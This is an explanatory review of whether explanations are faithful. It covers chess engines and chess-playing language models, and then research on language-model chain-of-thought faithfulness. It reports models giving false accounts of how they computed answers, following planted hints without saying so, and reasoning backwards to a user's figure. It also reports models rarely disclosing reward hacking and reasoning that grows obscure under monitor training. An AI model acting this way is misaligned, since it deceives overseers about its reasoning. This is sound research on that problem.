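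Ready-made sentences can still mislead. The same explanation describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. The search had run only 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, so many of these "wins" are probably based on only a few simulated games each. The figures may be accurate, but as a claim about how good the moves are, the description is almost certainly false. Kowalski and colleagues find their sentences repetitive and too technical, and want a language model to rewrite them. Rewriting would make the sentences easier to read but could bring back errors like the one about Down.

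Even a careful rewriting loses information. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured the loss by testing whether a player could follow an engine's strategy from a description. They built a small tree for each of 100 chess puzzles, with Stockfish's best move at every turn and up to three replies by the opponent. A language model described the tree, and a player tried to solve the puzzle using the description. At each turn, the test continued with the opponent's reply that the player had handled worst.

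Descriptions of the tree helped language models play better, but usually less than the tree itself did. A list of concepts such as "fork" typically helped very little. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is "beneficial but lossy". They call a description faithful if it lets the player recover the engine's moves. This is a good test of whether the description conveys what to play, but not of whether it conveys why, because the tree leaves out most of the lines that made Stockfish reject other moves.

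### Training on explanations built from search

QUEEN, which Bhaskar and colleagues built in 2026, plays chess and explains its moves. It combines one of Leela's networks with SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. Sixteen added connections carry the activations for each square from Leela's layers into the language model at different depths. As the language model writes each word, its own activations determine which squares it draws on most.

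They first trained only these connections and the symbols for pieces and squares, using questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stood on a file or which would attack a square after a series of moves. On new positions, accuracy ranged from 96% for the hardest questions, about attacks and legal moves in future positions, to more than 99.9% for simple questions about the board. The language model can therefore get a lot of information about the position from Leela's activations.

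In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether connecting a language model to Leela's internal activations works better than passing on Leela's output as text. They trained two versions of a language model on six chess tasks, including commentary. Both received Leela's top moves and scores in words, and one also received its activations. The version with activations earned higher rewards throughout training, a gap the researchers call "verbalization debt". People also preferred its commentary for strategic insight and depth. This is good evidence that the text leaves out useful information. It does not show that the better commentary reports how Leela evaluates the position, because a model can use the activations to write a more convincing rationale.

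Bhaskar and colleagues then trained their model to write full explanations. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate examples for 15,000 positions and kept 8,602 after removing those that recommended bad or illegal moves. Each explanation contains prose, a best move, a predicted line and an evaluation.

From then on, the model produces most of its own training material. It picks three promising moves in a position and explains the position that follows each one. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three texts into one explanation of the original position. Under its instructions, Qwen must recommend the move with the worst evaluation for the opponent and may not add its own analysis. Stockfish supplies a better move if all three candidates are mistakes, and corrects the final evaluation. The researchers discard the merged text if its main line is worse than the one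 the model first gave. Training on the remaining texts teaches the model to write in one attempt what previously took several explanations and a merge.

This resembles minimax, because a position is judged by the positions below it in the search tree. Suppose a merged text rejects a pawn move because a black knight then reaches g4. If the explanation of that later position mentioned the knight, the merged text reports the evidence accurately. But the choice depended on the evaluation attached to that explanation, and the knight may not have been the reason the evaluation was low.

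After training, the model no longer compares three texts before it recommends a move. In one example from the paper, QUEEN recommends moving the queen to c2 and only afterwards discusses what is wrong with the alternatives. Those written comparisons cannot have led to the choice, though the model may have made similar ones internally. The example also wrongly describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but no knight starts there.

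After seven rounds of this training, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol. These ratings use the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games. Each estimate comes from only 32 games against eight engines, so it could easily be off by 100 points. One round of training appeared to lower the rating, from 2539 to 2434.

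Bhaskar and colleagues judged the explanations by three qualities.

| Quality | Measure | QUEEN's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Playing strength in full games | Rating of 2697 |
| Substantiation | Share of predicted lines without a mistake | 68.8% in puzzles, 66.6% in ordinary positions |
| Coherence | Scores from 1 to 5 by GPT-5.6-Sol | Lines 3.51, concepts 2.76, fluency 4.45 |

A mistake here is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. The "lines" score covers bad or illegal moves in the analysis, and the "concepts" score false claims about forks, strong squares and similar ideas. QUEEN had the highest rating of the models tested but scored below all three leading commercial models on concepts, so a program can choose better moves than another and still describe them less accurately.

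None of the three measures tests faithfulness. The first two compare moves with strong play. For the third, coherence, the judge received the position, Stockfish's best lines and the explanation, but no information about how QUEEN had chosen its move. A program that produced the same moves and text by another method would get the same scores. The coherence scores are also the weakest of the three as evidence about the chess, because GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote QUEEN's first examples and judged its own explanations in the comparison.

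Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring faithfulness, checking whether QUEEN just copies Leela's top move and then invents a reason for it. They used 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN played Leela's top move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1% and some other move in 14.7%, which makes simple copying unlikely. But QUEEN could still choose its own move before writing anything and then give reasons that played no part in the choice. Researchers could check for this by training it to name a move immediately. If it nearly always named the same move without the analysis, the written reasons would probably not be what determines its play.

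Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a variant without GPT-5.6-Sol's examples. They built a tree of lines for each position, scored the lines with Stockfish, and added some plausible human mistakes so that the text could explain what was wrong with them. To write the text, they calculated how each move changed the features in Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation, then put up to three of the largest changes into ready-made sentences, such as one about a knight move centralising the knight and giving it more scope.

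The comparisons in these training texts are faithful to the search, because a program wrote that one line was better than another only when the tree contained the replies needed to support it. The descriptions are not faithful to the scores, since they came from handwritten terms that Stockfish's neural evaluation did not use when it produced those scores. The sentence about the knight is therefore a rationale, even though a chess engine supplied both the score and the feature. The variant nevertheless started with a higher rating than the main version (2115 against 1782) and was still ahead after three rounds of further training (2497 against 2346). So a model can learn to play well from explanations whose stated reasons did not produce the scores.

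### Explaining the model's own move

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, asked language models to solve 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess and explain their moves. The main test, which Parfenova calls move recoverability, checks whether a second model, the decoder, can infer the move from the board and the explanation with the move hidden. In one puzzle, a model moved a piece from e5 to e6, although the solution was d5 to e4. The decoder inferred e5 to e6, so the remaining text contained some information about the model's choice.

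For 50 of the puzzles, Parfenova used two other models as decoders and gave them different combinations of the board and GPT-4.1-mini's explanation. The table shows how often each decoder's first guess was the move GPT-4.1-mini had played.

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |
| Board and explanation with the move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
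| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Explanation with no board | 0% | 0% |

When given the full explanation, the decoders recovered the move mainly by copying it. With the move hidden, Llama's recovery rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 and Qwen's from 0.74 to 0.02. Llama still recovered the move for about 11 of 150 explanations, compared with 7 when it saw only the board, but neither decoder's improvement over the board alone was distinguishable from chance.

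Part of the fall in recovery came from unreadable answers, which Parfenova counted as failures. Llama returned a readable move for 88% of the full explanations but only 44% of those with the move hidden. Among readable answers alone, Llama's recovery still fell from 78% to 17%, and Qwen's from 89% to 5%.

When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations of all 200 puzzles, it recovered the hidden move 38% to 40% of the time. It may have interpreted its own wording more accurately, or it may have chosen the same move again because it was given the same board. Parfenova reports no test in which this decoder received only the board, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the text conveyed the move.

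GPT-4.1-mini recovered the correct solution from its explanations much less often, between 6% and 9% of the time. It had found the solution in only about 8% of its attempts, and a faithful explanation of a bad move should point to that move, so this gap is not evidence of unfaithfulness. The gap does show that an explanation can convey a choice without indicating whether the choice was good.

Familiar chess vocabulary in an explanation was not a reliable sign of a correct move either. In pawn endings, recovery was 55% when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as promotion, and 26% when it did not, but the share of correct moves was only slightly higher, at 14% compared with 11%. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned an expected theme also had higher recovery but a lower share of correct moves. These results fit the low scores that most models received in Press and Golubev's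 motif test when prompted directly.

Irrelevant explanations can even make a model less accurate. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5 32B, rank every legal move by the probability it assigned to each. When the model also received a short explanation of a different puzzle, the share of puzzles with the correct move in its top three fell by 16 percentage points. With a longer, calculation-style one, the share fell by 18 points. Language models evidently take account of chess reasoning in their input, even when it is about a different position.

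Recoverability is only a proxy for faithfulness, as Parfenova acknowledges. A model could choose a move for another reason and then write that it "brings the king closer to the last white pawn", which might identify the move without explaining the choice. A faithful explanation could also fail to identify the move, since "the other rook moves lose a pawn" may be the real reason for a choice but leave several possible moves. The usual method of hiding the move left words about promotion in 57% of a sample of explanations, while a stricter method removed all mentions of squares, which may have been part of the real reason.

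The models in this study were also mostly small or old. GPT-4.1-mini produced a legal move in only about half of its attempts, and most of the others did much worse. GPT-5.6-Sol's first move was free of serious mistakes in 87% of the ordinary positions that Bhaskar and colleagues used. Newer models may therefore write more specific explanations, but these may not be more faithful, because training can improve a model's moves while making its reasoning worse.

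Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained two eight-billion-parameter models on examples that list several candidate moves, state a win rate for each and then choose the best. Both models then chose the move with their own highest stated win rate at least 96% of the time. Next, the researchers rewarded the models only for the quality of the final move. The share of correct moves rose from about 21% to more than 53%, but one model now chose its highest-rated move only 72% of the time, and the other only 31%. In nearly 70% of its answers, the second model played a different move from the one its written comparison favoured, so the comparison cannot be a faithful account of those choices.

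In another version, Kim and colleagues also rewarded accurate claims in the reasoning that a program could check, such as correctly calling a move a capture or stating a win rate close to Stockfish's. Agreement rose to about 98% for both models, and their moves were no worse. This makes the reasoning more useful to a reader. But a model could still choose a move first and then give it the highest win rate, so agreement alone does not show that the reasoning is faithful.

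The material a model learns from before this stage also matters. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained one version of a small model mainly to name the best move and another mainly to write out a whole line of best play. Both played well after further training with rewards, but the first version's reasoning often had little to do with its moves. In one answer, the reasoning covered moving the king to f2 and a vague plan to activate the rooks, but the model then played b2b3, which the reasoning had not included. The version trained on whole lines largely avoided this problem.

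Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the first version had learned to find strong moves internally but could not put the reasons into words. Their evidence is another language model's ratings of how well each move followed from the reasoning. These ratings agreed fairly well with those of one human expert (a correlation of 0.68) and less well with those of a second (0.43). The rating model was given only the text and the move, so it could detect reasoning that did not fit the move, but not fitting reasoning that the playing model had made up afterwards. To test whether a written line determined the move, researchers would have to change the line partway through and see whether the playing model then chose a different move.

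## How faithfully AI models explain their own reasoning

A language model can give a convincing reason for its answer whether or not that reason affected the answer, because it learned from text full of reasons people gave for similar answers. People often take its explanation as a report of what happened inside the model. An annotator who explains an engine's move in the vocabulary of human games similarly gives plausible reasons that may not have affected the engine's choice.

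### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two numbers without writing out any working. They first built a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name. They then mapped which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, the process goes roughly as follows:

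1. On one path, the model makes a rough estimate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On a parallel path, the model works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model outputs 95.

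The researchers also asked Claude for the sum as an ordinary question, told it to answer in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made it use the schoolbook method it described.

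The reply holds up as a merit claim because it correctly shows that the sum is 95, but as a process claim it is mostly false. It describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens column, whereas the trace shows the model roughly estimating the whole sum. The reply's first step is close to faithful, since the model does look up the last digit of 6 + 9, as many people do. The reply resembles confabulation, though it is unclear whether a model can be sincere about its methods as a person can.

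Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, suggests why the model's explanation of how it adds differs from how it actually adds. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add internally without such examples and developed its own method.

The evidence for that method is fairly strong. The researchers plotted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so their labels do not depend on one example. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model adds the volume number, 36, to 1959 to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

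The example is weaker evidence about how often models misdescribe themselves. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the model's computation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Claude also answered in one word. If it had written out the columns first, those digits could have helped produce the answer, and its schoolbook account might have been true.

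### Planted hints

Anthropic says that tracing a model's internal computation takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Most researchers therefore test explanations using only the model's outputs, by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the answer, mentions the hint.

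*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag around the question. All eleven models chose the hinted answer more often than they did without a hint, and many often did not mention the hint in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, the difference was only 3 points.

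The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* compares how often 30 models follow hints and mention them in their reasoning. All 30 sometimes followed wrong hints. The post therefore disputes Anthropic's reports that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most others and rarely mentioned them. For these and other recent commercial models, however, the test could use only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

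All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the study design, because a correct hint appears only on a question that the model first got wrong, and the model may solve it on the second attempt without using the hint. Excluding every question that a model ever solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. A wrong hint also often conflicts with the model's own working, which may make the model more likely to write about it, while a correct hint can influence the answer without causing a conflict.

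In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a hint led a model to switch to the wrong answer it suggested, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not strongly related to model size. It also varied greatly with the source of the hint.

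| Where the hinted answer supposedly came from | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% |

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who reads only the answer will therefore usually see no mention of the hint, even when the reasoning mentions it.

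This kind of test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the six types of hint that Young and the LessWrong post use. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints it had used only 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

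Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, too far from Chen and colleagues' figure for chance to explain the difference. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies probably judged the reasoning differently. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* supports the second explanation. When an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged R1's reasoning, the rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same text to be far more faithful. Comparing models within one study is therefore much safer than comparing rates between studies.

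Hints can also be less obvious than a suggested answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models for opinions, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and gave them clues to the user's own views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in material returned by a tool, such as emails. They counted how often a model's answer matched the user's views although its reasoning never recorded a decision to tailor it. For all 15 models, this happened more often when the clues were in the tool material, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

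Gema and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. It rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, and reading the chain of thought raised that rate by less than two percentage points.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but not whether the written steps led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found examples of steps that did and steps that did not. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the trace included the square root of 64, as the written steps did. The model could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace contained no sign of a calculation.

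In another prompt, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine. In the trace, it worked backwards to this value from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, Claude kept finding that the square root of 64 was 8, whatever the user suggested.

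This closely resembles annotation by result. Dhoot and colleagues found something similar when comparing versions of the open model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training. An early version often worked out the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion.

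Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can hide a hint's influence in this way only if it can use the hint without writing anything down. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that the model had to compute, for example by doing modular arithmetic. For most models, the rate of following the hint without saying so fell to about the rate at which they chose the same answer with no hint. GPT-5.5's excess over that no-hint rate fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but nearly always wrote that it was doing so.

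These results support the argument, although some models may not have used the harder hints because they could not work them out. Models also often wrote out the working for hints that they could have decoded without writing anything out. This helps anyone reading the reasoning now, but it seems to be a habit that further training could remove.

Researchers can test a chain of thought more directly by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied a lot between tasks. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved pieces of reasoning from one decision to another in simple grid worlds. When they then made the model act immediately, its action followed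 the reasoning they had moved. A similar test could show whether a chess model's written analysis determines its move.

If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model may still have used the stated reasoning, because it may have another way to reach the same answer, just as a second rook can guard a square after the first is removed. If the answer changes, the stated reasoning may still be incomplete, because a hint can influence the text without appearing in it.

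Comparing the influences a model states with those researchers measure can reveal omissions of this kind without planted hints. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) measured which concepts in a question most affected a model's answer, then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned them. Suppose that changing a patient's age changes the treatment a model recommends, but changing the patient's blood pressure does not. An explanation that mentions only blood pressure is then unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to a doctor. The study tested three models on two sets of questions and found that explanations could be plausible but unfaithful. The method resembles removing a chess piece to see whether the engine changes its move, and it can go wrong in the same way, because changing one detail may alter the meaning of others.

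### A test with poker hands

A study of poker comes closer to the problem of explaining game moves. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em. Before each decision, the model stated its estimated chance of winning the hand and the pot odds, which are the smallest chance of winning at which paying to stay in would break even. The model was supposed to fold if its estimate was lower than the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call.

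The models almost always carried out the decision they had stated. When the decision was explicitly labelled, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a different action only 0.7% of the time. When Wang instead used a program to search the reasoning for phrases such as "best to call", the measured rate was a misleadingly high 26.4%, mainly because the reasoning mentioned several options before settling on one.

However, the stated decision often did not follow from the stated numbers. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and repeated the rule, which required a raise. It then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 653 wrong Haiku decisions that Wang could analyse, 218 had this mismatch. In all but one of these, Haiku chose a more cautious action than the rule required.

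The rule therefore did not determine these decisions. A general preference for caution probably had more influence, because an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A similar caution may explain the forgotten puzzles in Leela's network. Wang's comparison would still not detect a model that chose its action first and then produced numbers to justify it.

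### Models that describe themselves correctly

Models can sometimes report accurately on their own decisions. In one experiment in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller version of it made choices on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* would prefer. The researchers estimated from 100 choices per character how much weight the model gave each attribute of the options, then asked the model to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model. Training on the same task with other characters raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70.

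Accuracy at this level would make an explanation fairly useful. But an outside observer might also be accurate, because anyone who knows Jean Valjean was poor could guess that price would matter to him. The model may have worked out the weights the same way, without any special access to how it had chosen.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports a stricter test, in which researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a given prompt. They then trained other models on the same facts to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the others did, and one continued to do so after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour.

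*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions this evidence because the models needed training before they did well and differ from one another in ways that complicate the comparison. When the researchers tested models without extra training, they found no introspection about language. The disagreement continued into 2026, when *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* cited both *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* and *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check*.

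Predicting a decision is also easier than explaining it. Luke McShane could probably predict many of his own chess moves, but he finds gaps when he tries to reconstruct how he chose them.

A related claim is that strong models can tell when their own reasoning is bad. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which studies reasoning without planted hints, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify its own illogical steps when it reviewed them in a separate session. It flagged all 13 questions on which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so the result may mostly reflect a tendency to flag too much. Even if a model can reliably find a fault on review, it might not have detected the fault while writing.

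Training can make models mention more of what influences them, though ordinary training for correct answers has had limited success. Chen and colleagues found that it helped at first, but the share of hints the model acknowledged levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. When models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they disclosed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

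*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports better results from four changes to the training method, all of which substantially raised the share of hints that models mentioned. To test whether these mentions affected the answers, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning. After the modified training, answers depended more on the version in the reasoning, so the new mentions had become part of how the model reached its answer.

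### How far the comparison with engine commentary goes

An explanation that a model gives after its answer, like the one for 36 + 59, is close to an annotation. Nunn could see only the moves when he annotated Deep Blue's games, but a model's internal activity from the original answer is still available while it writes the explanation. Even so, the addition explanation left out most of the process.

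Nothing Nunn wrote could have changed Deep Blue's move, but when a model reasons in writing before it answers, every word becomes part of its input for the next one. A chain of thought may therefore be part of the process it describes, so it can be faithful in a way that no annotation can. Pressure to please readers is also more dangerous for a chain of thought than for an annotation, which has no effect on the engine. Dhoot and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor could make the reasoning obscure while the unwanted behaviour continued.

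Search records are also easier to read than a network's activations. An entry such as "Qb6 53" in Deep Blue's log gives a move and its score. Researchers who have a model's parameters can record every number it computes and run it again, but they have to infer what each activation represents. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) says the main obstacle to testing models' explanations of themselves is that the true explanation is not known. It adds that outsiders often cannot inspect the internals of commercial models.

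This difference is smaller than it seems. Deep Blue's log did not show why the score for Qb6 fell, and both Stockfish and Leela now use networks to evaluate the positions they search. Reruns can be unreliable for language models as well as for Deep Blue. In the LessWrong comparison, GPT and Gemini models gave varying answers even at a setting meant to make output repeatable.

A game also has a reliable check on whether a move was good. Anyone who doubts Nunn's praise of 37.Be4 can analyse it with Stockfish, but no engine can score a model's plan for reorganising a hospital's appointments. The results might take months to appear and would depend on much besides the plan. Readers would have to rely more on how convincing the explanation sounds, which is weak evidence even in chess.

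This makes merit claims harder to check but matters less for process claims. Gema and colleagues used opinion questions with no correct answers and could still test whether models tailored their answers without recording the decision to do so. Wang compared Haiku's decisions with the rule Haiku itself had stated, which did not depend on whether the rule was good poker.

Few studies seem to have tested explanations of plans with many steps. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) includes 41 questions about programs that play a survival game. Ten of the questions concern a program's plans, such as what it will do next. Others are about why it makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or whether it would change its plan if it knew where to find a diamond. But these questions test a system that explains another program's behaviour, which is the annotator's task.

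In *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), researchers asked an agent to list the actions it would take, such as picking up an object and heating it, and kept the list in its input as it worked. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the plan and compared the agent's internal activity with and without it. If the plan's effect fades quickly, as the title suggests, the plan would be a poor explanation of the agent's later steps. But the plan also makes the input longer, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers recommend further tests with shuffled plans and filler text of the same length.

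Poetry may offer a simpler test, because Lindsey and colleagues found short plans inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, features for a word that could end the line were often active, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers activated features for a different word in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Researchers could record these features, then ask the model which word it was planning to use and check whether its answer matches. They would have to record the features first, because the question itself might cause the model to form a plan.
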